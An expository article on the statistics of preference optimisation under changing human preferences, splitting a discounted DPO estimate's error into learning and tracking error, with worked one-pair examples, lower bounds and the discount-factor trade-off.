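# Learning error and tracking error in online preference optimisation, and when the estimate stays in its parameter set

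## What is being estimated, and what is the parameter set?

Preference optimisation fits a model to choices instead of scores. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A fitting procedure then finds the parameter that best explains many thousands of these choices, and developers use it to make a language model favour the responses people like. The standard analysis assumes that preferences stay fixed while the data are collected. If preferences change, the fitted parameter is wrong for two reasons. Learning error arises because the labels are limited and noisy, and tracking error arises because some labels reflect preferences people no longer hold. Either error can put the estimate outside the bounded parameter set that the proofs assume.

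### From choices to a likelihood

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a to a prompt x a number r(x, a), the reward, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(a beats a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Two equally good responses each win half the time, while a gap of 1 gives the better one 73% of the comparisons and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. If a response wins with probability p, its gap over the other is the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)). The same model applies outside language models. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) also consider chess players and search results, where the hidden number is skill or relevance and the randomness covers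 anything from an unlucky game to an inexpert rater.

Nobody observes r, so developers estimate it by maximum likelihood. They choose the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that minimises the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. In the older pipeline, they then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against that fitted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can do without the separate reward model.

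### The reward implicit in a policy

A policy π(a|x) is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses. Developers want a policy with high expected reward that stays near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training. So they maximise expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. The positive number τ sets the price of moving. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

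π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = τ log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues therefore substitute the policy's implicit reward, τ log(π/π_ref), into the likelihood and fit the policy in one step, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

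Suppose training has doubled the probability of one response relative to the reference and halved that of the other. The two log-ratios then differ by log 4, about 1.39. At τ = 1, this policy implies that people choose the first response 80% of the time, compared with 53% at τ = 0.1.

### Log-linear policies

A modern language model is too complicated for most proofs, so the theory works with log-linear policies, in which π_θ(a|x) is proportional to exp(φ(x, a)·θ). Here φ(x, a) is a fixed list of d numbers, the features, describing the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, interpret φ as the output of a language model without its last layer and θ as the weights of that layer. If the reference policy belongs to the same family, with parameter θ_ref, the normalising terms cancel once more and the predicted log-odds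 of a over a′ become

τ z·(θ − θ_ref), where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′).

This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and θ as the parameter to estimate. Freezing the features is a simplification. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) also freeze them in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and acknowledge that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, could keep adjusting its features during reward learning.

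### Preferences that move

In the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, the reward can change from one time step to the next, so r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, t). The formula for the probability of a win stays the same. The idea comes from sport, where a team's strength changes over a season. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) cites a 1994 model of tournament data by Fahrmeir and Tutz, and *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) notes that a Bayesian version underlies the Glicko rating system.

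*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) extends the dynamic model to DPO. Each of the n comparisons has a time step t_i between 1 and T − 1, where T is the present, when the policy has to perform. Each step t has a true parameter θ*_t, which is the parameter of the policy that maximises that step's reward minus the KL penalty. The only assumption about how θ*_t changes is an upper bound on the total distance it moves. The target is θ*_T alone, and the dataset contains no comparisons from step T.

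To favour recent data they minimise a discounted loss,

−Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(τ z_i·(θ − θ_ref)),

where z_i is the winner's features minus the loser's and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest step has weight 1, one from the step before has weight γ, and so on back. With γ = 0.95, the value Son and colleagues use on two of their three language-model datasets, the weight halves about every thirteen and a half steps, and the oldest of 100 steps counts for 0.6% as much as the newest. As γ approaches 1 the loss turns back into that of ordinary DPO. Whatever γ is, a single θ has to account for every comparison, including those that θ*_1 or θ*_50 generated. Discounting makes the outdated ones count for less and does not correct them.

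### The set Θ

Son and colleagues assume that every true parameter lies in Θ, the ball of radius W around the origin, and that no feature vector is longer than L. The difference between two feature vectors therefore has length at most 2L. If the reference parameter is zero, which means the reference policy is uniform, the true log-odds of a preference can't exceed 2τLW in absolute value. When τ, L and W all equal 1, every preference probability must lie between about 12% and 88%. Restricting the parameters to Θ therefore assumes that people are never closer to unanimous than this on any pair of responses.

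We have to assume some bound on the scores. Shah and colleagues prove that without one, the worst-case estimation error grows without limit, and they attribute this to the difficulty of estimating extreme probabilities. Preferences of 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same in a sample of a few hundred votes, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2.

The required radius W also depends on τ. If the reward is linear in the features, r = w·φ, then by the formula for π* the optimal policy has parameter θ_ref + w/τ. The same w therefore puts this parameter ten times further from θ_ref at τ = 0.1, which Son and colleagues use for language models, than at τ = 1, which they use in simulations. A radius that is more than large enough at τ = 1 may be too small at τ = 0.1.

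Several values of θ can satisfy a bound on length and still predict the same choices, because choices depend only on reward gaps. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing observable, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the optimal policy either. But the distance between the estimate and the true θ is undefined until this ambiguity is removed. In the simplest case, each response has its own feature, and θ is a list of scores. The lists (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) then predict identical choices. Requiring the coordinates to sum to zero keeps (1, 0, −1) and excludes every shifted copy. Shah and colleagues impose this constraint on their scores, while Ray Chowdhury and colleagues and Son and colleagues impose it on policy parameters.

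The sum-to-zero constraint is less well founded for general features. Comparisons cannot detect movement along a direction v if z·v = 0 for every feature difference z, and that direction need not be the all-ones vector. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first coordinate. The constraint still singles out one parameter here, because the data determine the second coordinate and the first must be its negative. With richer features there may be no undetectable direction, and then the constraint rules out parameters that could be true. In the simulation by Son and colleagues, for example, the true parameter starts at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), whose coordinates sum to 4, and turns gradually to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). This violates the stated assumption but does not harm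 the experiment, because the features vary enough for comparisons to determine the sum.

The constraint also cannot make up for missing data. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an item from one pair with an item from the other, neither the data nor the constraint determines how the two pairs rank against each other. Shah and colleagues therefore require that a chain of comparisons connect every item to every other. This is a basic form of coverage, the condition that the comparisons carry information about every direction of the parameter.

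The true parameter is assumed to lie in Θ, but the estimate can fall outside it because the usual fitting rule does not restrict the search to Θ. Son and colleagues minimise their loss over the whole of d-dimensional space, with a ridge penalty proportional to λ‖θ‖². The penalty pulls the raw estimate θ̂ towards zero but does not guarantee that its norm stays within W. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, also assume a bounded true parameter and search the whole space in their standard maximum-likelihood fit. Zhu and colleagues search only inside the parameter set. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, whose analysis Son and colleagues build on, remark that earlier work assumed without saying so that the unrestricted estimate lies in Θ, and that no proof of this exists. The assumption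 matters because the constants in the error bounds hold only inside Θ.

### Offline and online fitting

In offline fitting, the dataset is complete before fitting starts. The learner fits θ once, and the test is how much less reward the resulting policy earns at step T than the best policy for that step. The theory of Son and colleagues covers only the offline case, and they leave the online case to later work.

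In online fitting, the learner repeatedly chooses a comparison, sees the label and refits, and the reward lost in every round counts. The closest mathematical model is the generalised linear bandit that Faury and colleagues study. In each round, their learner picks a vector from those on offer and receives a random reward whose mean is an increasing function of that vector's product with θ*_t. If the increasing function is logistic and the vector is a feature difference, this is the label model above. In language-model training, Li and colleagues distinguish passive collection, which uses a fixed dataset, from active collection, in which the learner selects the queries. They treat deployment as a further stage, in which the model answers users and keeps learning from their feedback.

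A learner that chooses its own comparisons can collect data on directions where its estimate is uncertain, but its earlier mistakes also influence which data it collects next. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalised summaries of reviews, gives a small example in which a simulated user's interest gradually shifts from one aspect of the reviews to another. Both versions of the system lagged behind this shift because feedback arrives only after each interaction. The version that selected its evidence partly at random recovered better, which the paper attributes to randomness keeping the system from getting stuck on its early selections.

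### One pair of responses

One dimension is enough to illustrate the fit. Suppose a rater compares one pair of responses, A and B, once per step from step 1 to step T − 1. In units where τz = 1 and θ_ref = 0, θ*_t is the log-odds of A over B at step t, and Θ is the interval from −W to W. Since θ is already the difference between two rewards, it needs no zero-sum constraint. Let o_t be 1 when the rater chooses A and 0 when the rater chooses B.

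Each comparison contributes σ(θ) − o_t to the slope of the loss, times its discount weight. Leaving out the ridge penalty, the estimate is the θ at which these contributions cancel:

Σ_t γ^(T − t − 1) (σ(θ) − o_t) = 0.

Hence σ(θ̂) = p̂, where p̂ is the discounted share of votes for A, and θ̂ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). The less probable a vote is under the current fit, the more strongly it pulls on the estimate. At p̂ = 0.7, a vote for A pulls the estimate up with strength 0.3 and a vote for B pulls it down with strength 0.7, so the pulls balance when seven votes in ten go to A.

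As the record grows, the total weight approaches 1/(1 − γ). Once the record is long, one more label o changes the share from p̂ to γp̂ + (1 − γ)o. With γ = 0.9, the estimate changes as follows:

| Share for A before | θ̂ before | θ̂ after a vote for A | θ̂ after a vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.06 | 1.77 |

In the top row, a single vote moves the estimate by 0.20 in either direction. In the bottom row, one dissenting vote changes the share by less than a tenth but moves the estimate by 1.17. The logistic curve is nearly flat when the share is close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the share corresponds to a large change in θ̂. If all the labels so far are identical, or there is only one, p̂ is 0 or 1 and θ̂ is minus or plus infinity, which is why Son and colleagues add the ridge penalty.

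If W = 2, the true chance of a vote for A never exceeds 88%, and the bottom row starts outside Θ. The arithmetic is the same because it doesn't involve W.

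## How does the error split into learning and tracking?

We can't tell from a single old label which error it adds to. Suppose a rater chose B over A forty steps ago, and most people now prefer A. Most people may have preferred B at the time, or they may already have preferred A, with this rater in the minority. Son and colleagues point out that a method which ignores time treats both cases as label noise. But as the dataset grows, minority votes average out and outdated majorities do not. We can use this difference to define the two errors in a few lines of algebra.

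### From a zero gradient to two sums

Fix an order for the two responses in each comparison. Let z_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let o_i be 1 if the rater chose the first and 0 otherwise. Write w_i = γ^(T − t_i − 1) for the discount weight. The loss that Son and colleagues analyse is the discounted loss divided by n, plus a ridge penalty (λcτ²/2)‖θ‖². Here c is the curvature constant, the smallest slope of the logistic function over all feature differences and all parameters in Θ. Collect the parts of the gradient that depend on θ into one function:

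g(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i τ w_i σ(τ z_i·(θ − θ_ref)) z_i + λcτ²θ.

The rest of the gradient is −(1/n) Σ_i τ w_i o_i z_i. At the raw estimate the whole gradient is zero, so

g(θ̂) = (1/n) Σ_i τ w_i o_i z_i.

Each comparison has two probabilities. Let p_i be the chance that a rater chose the first response at step t_i, under the parameter of that time, and let q_i be the chance that a rater would choose it today, under θ*_T. The label is o_i = p_i + ε_i, where the noise ε_i averages zero. If p_i = 0.7, for example, ε_i is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3. Substituting p_i + ε_i for o_i and subtracting g(θ*_T) gives an exact identity:

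g(θ̂) − g(θ*_T) = S_learn + S_track, where

S_learn = (1/n) Σ_i τ w_i ε_i z_i − λcτ²θ*_T,

S_track = (1/n) Σ_i τ w_i (p_i − q_i) z_i.

S_learn contains the noise and the ridge penalty's pull towards zero. S_track contains only differences between past and present probabilities.

Son and colleagues turn each sum into a single number with a data-weighted norm. Let Σ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i w_i z_i z_iᵀ, a matrix that is large in the directions that recent comparisons cover well. Then

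learning error = (2/(τ²c)) ‖S_learn‖ and tracking error = (2/(τ²c)) ‖S_track‖, with ‖v‖² = v·(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹v.

The norm uses the inverse matrix because the sums are differences between gradients, and a given difference corresponds to a smaller gap in θ where there are more data. Dividing by c allows for the flattest part of the logistic curve, where θ̂ is most sensitive to the labels. The factor 2 accounts for moving the estimate back into Θ, which comes later. One equation in the original paper's appendix mistakenly prints the tracking sum for both the learning and tracking terms, but the definitions that follow it are correct.

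### The noise-free estimate

Faury and colleagues turn the two sums into gaps between parameters. They introduce a noise-free estimate θ̄, which minimises the same discounted loss after two changes. Each label o_i becomes its true probability p_i, and the ridge penalty pulls towards θ*_T instead of towards zero. Setting the gradient of this altered loss to zero gives

g(θ̄) = (1/n) Σ_i τ w_i p_i z_i + λcτ²θ*_T,

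and therefore

g(θ̂) − g(θ̄) = S_learn and g(θ̄) − g(θ*_T) = S_track.

Faury and colleagues also prove that g never takes the same value at two different parameters. So S_learn is zero exactly when θ̂ = θ̄, and S_track is zero exactly when θ̄ = θ*_T. Learning error is the gap between θ̂ and θ̄, and tracking error is the gap between θ̄ and θ*_T.

Centring the penalty at θ*_T instead of zero puts the effect of λ into the learning error. If the penalty still pulled towards zero, θ̄ would differ from θ*_T even when preferences had never changed, and some of the "tracking" error would be an effect of λ. Nobody can compute θ̄ from data alone, because it depends on the true probabilities and on θ*_T, the parameter the learner is trying to estimate. In a simulation, the experimenter sets both and can compute θ̄ with an ordinary fit.

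To put numbers on the two gaps in the one-pair example, take γ = 0.9, a long record and no ridge penalty. Suppose raters chose A with probability 0.3 until ten steps ago and with probability 0.7 since then. Votes from before the change still carry γ^10, or about 35%, of the total weight, so the noise-free share of votes for A is 0.561. Suppose also that, by chance, raters chose A a little more often than these probabilities imply, and the observed share is 0.65.

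| Parameter | Share for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Present truth, θ*_T | 0.700 | 0.847 |
| Noise-free estimate, θ̄ | 0.561 | 0.243 |
| Raw estimate, θ̂ | 0.650 | 0.619 |

Tracking error lowers the estimate by 0.604 and learning error raises it by 0.376, which leaves it 0.228 too low. Here the noise happened to cancel more than half of the tracking error. This isn't guaranteed, so the proofs bound the total error by the sum of the two sizes, which here is 0.980.

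### Linear models, and the words bias and variance

In a linear model the split has a closed form. The learner observes a number r_s = x_s·θ*_s + η_s, with noise η_s, instead of a choice between two responses. The estimator is discounted least squares, which Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019) used in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* to forget old data smoothly. With V = λI + Σ_s w_s x_s x_sᵀ, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, write the error as

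θ̂ − θ*_T = V⁻¹ Σ_s w_s x_s x_sᵀ(θ*_s − θ*_T) + V⁻¹(Σ_s w_s η_s x_s − λθ*_T).

They call the part with the parameter differences the bias part, and the part with the noise and λ the variance part. No curvature constant appears, because the slope of a straight line is the same everywhere. The noise-free estimate is explicit too:

θ̄ = V⁻¹(Σ_s w_s x_s x_sᵀθ*_s + λθ*_T).

*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) describes this as a weighted average of the true parameters, and calls its distance from the current true parameter the non-stationarity bias. The weights are matrices because an observation gives information about θ*_s only along its direction x_s.

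Tracking error and learning error correspond only roughly to bias and variance. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average value and the truth, and the variance is its spread around that average. The ridge term −λθ*_T is not random, so a textbook would count it as bias, but Wang and colleagues put it in the variance part. Preference data adds a second mismatch because the logistic function is curved, so noise that averages zero in the labels need not average zero in θ̂. In the one-pair example with γ = 0.9 and a constant 70% preference for A, the estimate is on average a little over 0.05 too high, even with no drift and no penalty. A textbook would call this bias, but it belongs to the learning error because it comes entirely from the noise.

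Other fields use different names for these two errors. *BECON* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning when preferences and budgets drift, splits the error in its estimate of current preferences into a statistical term and a staleness term, which correspond to learning and tracking. The phrase "tracking error" can also mean something else. In *A Regression-Based Prediction-Correction Method for Stochastic Time-Varying Optimization Problems* (2025), it means the expected distance from the estimate to the moving target, including sampling noise. A larger sample at each step can reduce that distance, but it does not reduce tracking error as Faury and colleagues and Son and colleagues define it.

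### Tracking error as a sum of moves

S_track compares each past parameter directly with the present one, but assumptions about drift usually limit how far the parameter moves over time. To connect the two, write the difference as a chain of single steps:

θ*_s − θ*_T = (θ*_s − θ*_(s+1)) + (θ*_(s+1) − θ*_(s+2)) + … + (θ*_(T−1) − θ*_T).

The intermediate parameters cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Substitute it into the bias part of the linear formula and group the terms by move instead of by observation. The bias part becomes

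Σ_k M_k (θ*_k − θ*_(k+1)), with M_k = V⁻¹ Σ_(s≤k) w_s x_s x_sᵀ.

A move between steps k and k + 1 makes every observation up to step k out of date, and M_k is their share of the total weight. In one dimension, with a long record, one observation per step and no penalty, this share is γ^m, where m is the number of observations since the move. With γ = 0.9, a move contributes 35% of its size to the error after ten observations and 4% after thirty.

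Preference data require one more step, because S_track contains differences in probability, while the moves are changes in θ. By the mean value theorem, p_i − q_i equals α_i τ z_i·(θ*_(t_i) − θ*_T), where α_i is the average slope of the logistic curve between the past and present log-odds. Both true parameters lie in Θ, so c ≤ α_i ≤ 1/4, and the telescoping argument works as before. The estimate θ̂ need not lie in Θ for this step, because it does not appear in S_track.

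The proofs then replace each move by its length and add up the lengths. The variation budget B_T limits this total, which Wang and colleagues call the path length P_T. Faury and colleagues telescope only over the last D steps. For older observations, they use the fact that any two points of Θ are at most 2W apart and that the discount leaves those observations a combined weight of at most γ^D/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues telescope over the whole record, so they do not need the artificial cut-off D.

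*BECON* has the simplest version of the argument. Its learner uses the last h steps equally, and the preference weights, which sum to one, move by at most √2·ρ per step. Preferences from j steps ago are therefore at most j√2·ρ from the present ones. The average distance over the window is at most √2·ρ(h + 1)/2, so doubling the window roughly doubles this bound.

### Three test cases

Without drift, θ*_t never changes, so p_i = q_i for every comparison and S_track is zero. The noise-free estimate then equals θ*_T for any γ, so the whole error is learning error. Some of it can remain even with unlimited data, because a ridge penalty of fixed strength pulls the estimate towards zero.

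Suppose so many people judge each comparison at each step that the share of votes equals the true probability. There is then no noise (every ε_i is zero), and only the ridge term remains in S_learn. The tracking error does not change. In the one-pair example, the estimate would be 0.243, still 0.604 below the true value, and asking more people on the same past dates would not improve it.

*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on a related problem, inferring a changing objective from observed decisions. The simulations contain no noise, which isolates the effect of drift. When the total movement of the parameter quadrupled, from 0.915 to 3.661, the mean error about doubled in a resource-allocation task, from 0.90 to 1.79, and rose by about 45% in a network-dispatch task, from 1.78 to 2.58. The paper acknowledges that the experiments,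 which tested only three levels of drift, support the claim that error increases with drift but not any particular formula for the increase.

**A change that has since reversed.** For the pair A and B, suppose instead that the 30% period lasted only ten steps and that raters chose A 70% of the time both before and after it. The current preference is the same as the original, so the net change is zero. The ten steps still carry γ^10 − γ^20, or 23%, of the weight, which lowers the noise-free share to 0.609 and θ̄ to 0.444, about 0.40 below the truth.

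Telescoping splits the error in the share into a contribution from each move. In units of probability, the fall from 70% to 30% contributes +0.049 and the later rise back to 70% contributes −0.139, for a total of −0.091. The contributions have opposite signs because the moves went in opposite directions. A proof that adds the lengths of the contributions gets 0.188, about twice the real error. If the reversal had happened forty steps earlier, the error in the share would be less than 0.002, but the variation budget would have to be just as large.

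Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2023) simulated a more extreme reversal for the earlier conference version, *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits*. Over 6,000 rounds, a two-dimensional parameter travels once around the unit circle, so the path length is 2π (about 6.28) and the net change is zero. If the data covered all directions evenly, an undiscounted fit at the end would average over the whole circle and put θ̄ near the centre, a full radius from the truth. Their formula for the linear version gives γ = 0.977, which makes the average age of the data about 44 rounds. The parameter moves only about 0.05 in that time, so θ̄ lags by about the same distance.

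### Errors outside the split

The derivation assumes that some θ reproduces the true probabilities at each step. If none does, the model class is wrong, and predictions can be poor even when learning and tracking errors are both zero. Suppose people choose response A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can produce this cycle. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points even with noise-free labels and preferences that never change.

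In a sense, tracking error also comes from a wrong model, since the fit uses one θ for data that several values of θ generated. But tracking error fades once preferences stop changing and new comparisons replace the old ones, whereas the error from an unsuitable model class remains.

Faury and colleagues simulated yes-or-no rewards from a logistic model whose parameter rotates during the middle third of the run. They tested linear and logistic algorithms, each with and without discounting, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Each logistic algorithm lost less reward than its linear counterpart. The two discounted algorithms lost the least reward overall, so in this setting ignoring the drift increased the loss more than fitting a linear model to logistic data did. However, lost reward also depends on how each algorithm explores.

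Incomplete optimisation adds a third error term. The identity for g(θ̂) holds because the gradient at θ̂ is zero. If training stops early at a parameter where the gradient is r, the right-hand side becomes S_learn + S_track + r. Further training on the same labels can shrink r, but it doesn't change S_learn or S_track. Son and colleagues take θ̂ to be the exact minimiser, so r does not appear in their theory.

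*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) does include a term for optimisation. It uses a DPO-style loss, and the term is the trained policy's loss minus the human policy's loss. This is broader than r because it can also include loss that arises when the trained policy cannot represent what the human does.

The training curves from Son and colleagues' simulation show why r needs separate attention. Final accuracy was about the same for γ between 0.5 and 0.9, but smaller values took more training steps to reach it. Similarly, a fit to only the last 10 time steps improved more slowly than a fit to the last 33, but ended close to it. The differences between these fits early in training had little to do with noise or drift.

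## Why can neither error be ruled out in advance?

No fitting rule can rule out either learning error or tracking error in advance. The proof for each error requires only two possible true parameters that produce the same or nearly the same labels. A fitting rule uses only the labels, so its estimate is nearly the same in both cases and wrong in at least one.

### Nearly identical labels

Suppose preferences never change, n raters compare A with B, and the log-odds of A over B are either 0 or a small number h. The chance of a vote for A is then either 1/2 or about 1/2 + h/4. Take n = 400 and h = 1/√n = 0.05. The expected number of votes for A is 200 if the log-odds are 0 and 205 if they are h, but the count typically varies by about 10 by chance. The best rule is to guess h when A gets more than 202 votes, and this guess is wrong about 40% of the time.

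The same holds for any n. The KL divergence between the two distributions of a single vote is log cosh(h/2), which is at most h²/8, so for n independent votes it is at most nh²/8. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two cases by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is at most h√n/4. At h = 1/√n this bound is 1/4, so for any rule that guesses which case is true, the two chances of a wrong guess add up to at least 3/4. An estimate less than h/2 from the truth would identify the right parameter, so no method can guarantee an error below 1/(2√n) with high probability.

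Shah and colleagues prove that, with d parameters and n large enough, the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least of order d/n. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, so another estimator could improve only the constant. *Ranking with Features* (2018) proves the same type of lower bound for any algorithm when the scores depend on features.

The log-odds are easiest to estimate when raters split evenly. If raters choose A with probability p, the standard deviation of the estimated log-odds from n votes is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 400 votes, this is 0.10 at p = 0.5 and 0.50 at p = 0.99.

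### A change after the last label

Even unlimited labels cannot rule out tracking error. Suppose θ*_t is 0 from step 1 to step T − 1 and then jumps to either +B or −B. The dataset ends at step T − 1, so its distribution is the same in both cases. The two possible values of θ*_T are 2B apart, so every estimate is at least B away from one of them. Knowing the earlier parameter exactly would not help. The same argument holds in d dimensions, with a vector of length B in place of the number B.

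If W = 2, B can be as large as 2 without either parameter leaving Θ. Half of raters would prefer A up to step T − 1, and at step T either 88% or 12% would. The assumptions of Son and colleagues permit this late jump, since their limit on total movement includes the move from T − 1 to T, and they note that the reward may change drastically at any point. The jump is therefore a useful test of any bound on the error at T. Faury and colleagues call the tracking error "incompressible" because it comes from the drift itself.

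A jump that happened slightly earlier leaves a little evidence. Suppose the parameter jumped from 0 to +0.5 or −0.5 and one rater has voted at each of the four steps since. The best rule for guessing the direction is to go with the majority and toss a coin for ties, and it is still wrong 32% of the time. The labels from before the jump are out of date and the four since are too few, so both errors contribute.

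Proofs of general lower bounds combine the two difficulties in this way. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, divide time into batches and randomly pick one of two nearly flat cost functions for each batch. The functions are so similar that a learner cannot reliably tell which one applies before the next draw. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, prove a lower bound for learning a classifier from recent data. For the latest r observations, they add a sampling error proportional to 1/√r to the greatest distance that the data distribution may have moved from its present state. For any algorithm, some sequence of distributions makes the error at least a constant times the smallest value of this sum over r, with probability at least 1/8. Their learner has one observation from the present, whereas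 a preference dataset that ends at T − 1 has none.

### What a variation budget limits

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced the variation budget to describe change without modelling it. They add up the largest change in the cost function from each step to the next and assume that the total stays below a given number. Faury and colleagues and Son and colleagues apply the idea to the parameter:

‖θ*_2 − θ*_1‖ + ‖θ*_3 − θ*_2‖ + … + ‖θ*_T − θ*_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T.

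This allows slow drift, sudden shocks and any mixture of the two. The older alternative was to count the changes, but Faury and colleagues point out that this greatly exaggerates the difficulty when there are many small changes. A learner that relied on the count would discard useful data too soon.

The budget was designed for losses summed over all T rounds. In that setting, a single jump adds to the loss only until the learner has enough new data, so limiting total movement also limits total loss. An offline fit has to perform only at time T, and the budget does not restrict when the movement happens, so all of it may occur in the last step.

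In the one-pair example, a move followed by m votes has weight γ^m in the error at T, so what counts is how recent the movement is. Adding up the weighted lengths gives the recency-weighted drift:

Σ_k γ^(T − 1 − k) |θ*_(k+1) − θ*_k|.

Near θ = 0, where the logistic curve is almost straight, the tracking error is at most about this large. The three histories below each use a budget of 1 and begin after the parameter has been constant for a long time.

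| How the parameter moved | Recency-weighted drift, γ = 0.9 | Recency-weighted drift, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at each of the last 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| One jump of 1, with 50 votes since | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| One jump of 1, between T − 1 and T | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A smaller γ helps greatly with the old jump but doesn't help with the latest one, because no votes have been cast since the latest jump.

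Like the unweighted total, recency-weighted drift ignores direction and can overstate the error. If the parameter alternately rises and falls by 0.01, the weighted total at γ = 0.9 is 0.10, but the lag is only about 0.005. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a similar classification problem, in which the distribution moves by Δ at every step but never gets further than Δ from its present state. Methods that choose their sample size from the per-step limit use about Δ^(−2/3) observations and guarantee an error of order Δ^(1/3). With Δ = 0.001 and constants ignored, that means 100 observations and an error of 0.1. A method that uses far more of the past can reduce the error in this problem to about 0.001 plus a sampling error that vanishes as the record grows.

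With several features, the weighted total can also be too small. Suppose the true weights on two features fall from (1, 1) to (0, 0). Comparisons from before the fall depend only on the sum of the two weights, and comparisons since then depend only on the second weight. The sum is 2 in the old data and the second weight is 0 in the new data, so the noise-free fit without a penalty is (2, 0). This is 2 away from the true weights, although they moved only √2 (about 1.41). Discounting makes no difference because (2, 0) fits both the old and the new comparisons perfectly. To correct the first weight, the learner needs recent comparisons that depend on it.

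Several early proofs for linear models left out this amplification. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) corrected the error, which was also in an earlier version of that paper. The correction multiplied the drift term by √(dH), where H is the number of steps between restarts. Faury and colleagues, who credit the discovery of the error to *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, recover the original rate when every feature vector lies along one of d fixed perpendicular axes, because old and new data then cannot mix directions as they do in the example. For general features, Wang and colleagues weight each move by the square root of the total discounted weight of the data before it, so a move's influence on their bound fades like γ^(m/2), half as fast as in one dimension.

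### The trade-off in γ

If the parameter drifts steadily, a learner can reduce the tracking error by lowering γ, but fewer votes then carry most of the weight, which increases the noise. The one-pair example shows by how much, assuming one vote per step, a long record, no ridge penalty, and a parameter that rises by 0.01 per step and is close to 0 at T.

A vote cast k steps before the latest one has a share (1 − γ)γ^k of the total weight. Each vote has variance 1/4, and the squared shares add up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The discounted fit is therefore as noisy as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) votes, which is its effective sample size. The slope of the logistic curve at 0 is 1/4, so an error in the share becomes four times as large in θ. This gives

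noise standard deviation ≈ 2√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)).

The lag depends on the average age of the data. The latest vote is one step old at T, the one before it is two steps old, and the weighted mean is 1/(1 − γ). At 0.01 per step,

lag ≈ 0.01/(1 − γ).

The root-mean-square error combines the two as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| γ | Effective sample size | Mean age in steps | Noise | Lag | Root-mean-square error |
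|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 19 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.954 | 42 | 22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.990 | 199 | 100 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The error is smallest near γ = 0.954, where neither part is close to zero. These first-order figures treat the logistic curve as a straight line. The approximation is good in the first two rows, but at γ = 0.99 the votes go back far enough that the curvature matters, and the exact lag is about 0.8.

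For slow drift of size δ per step, the best 1 − γ is close to δ^(2/3), and the smallest error is close to √3·δ^(1/3). Because of the cube root, halving the error requires drift eight times slower. Mazzetto and Upfal report the same cube-root dependence in the classical theory of drifting classifiers, where earlier work showed that no algorithm can improve on it in general.

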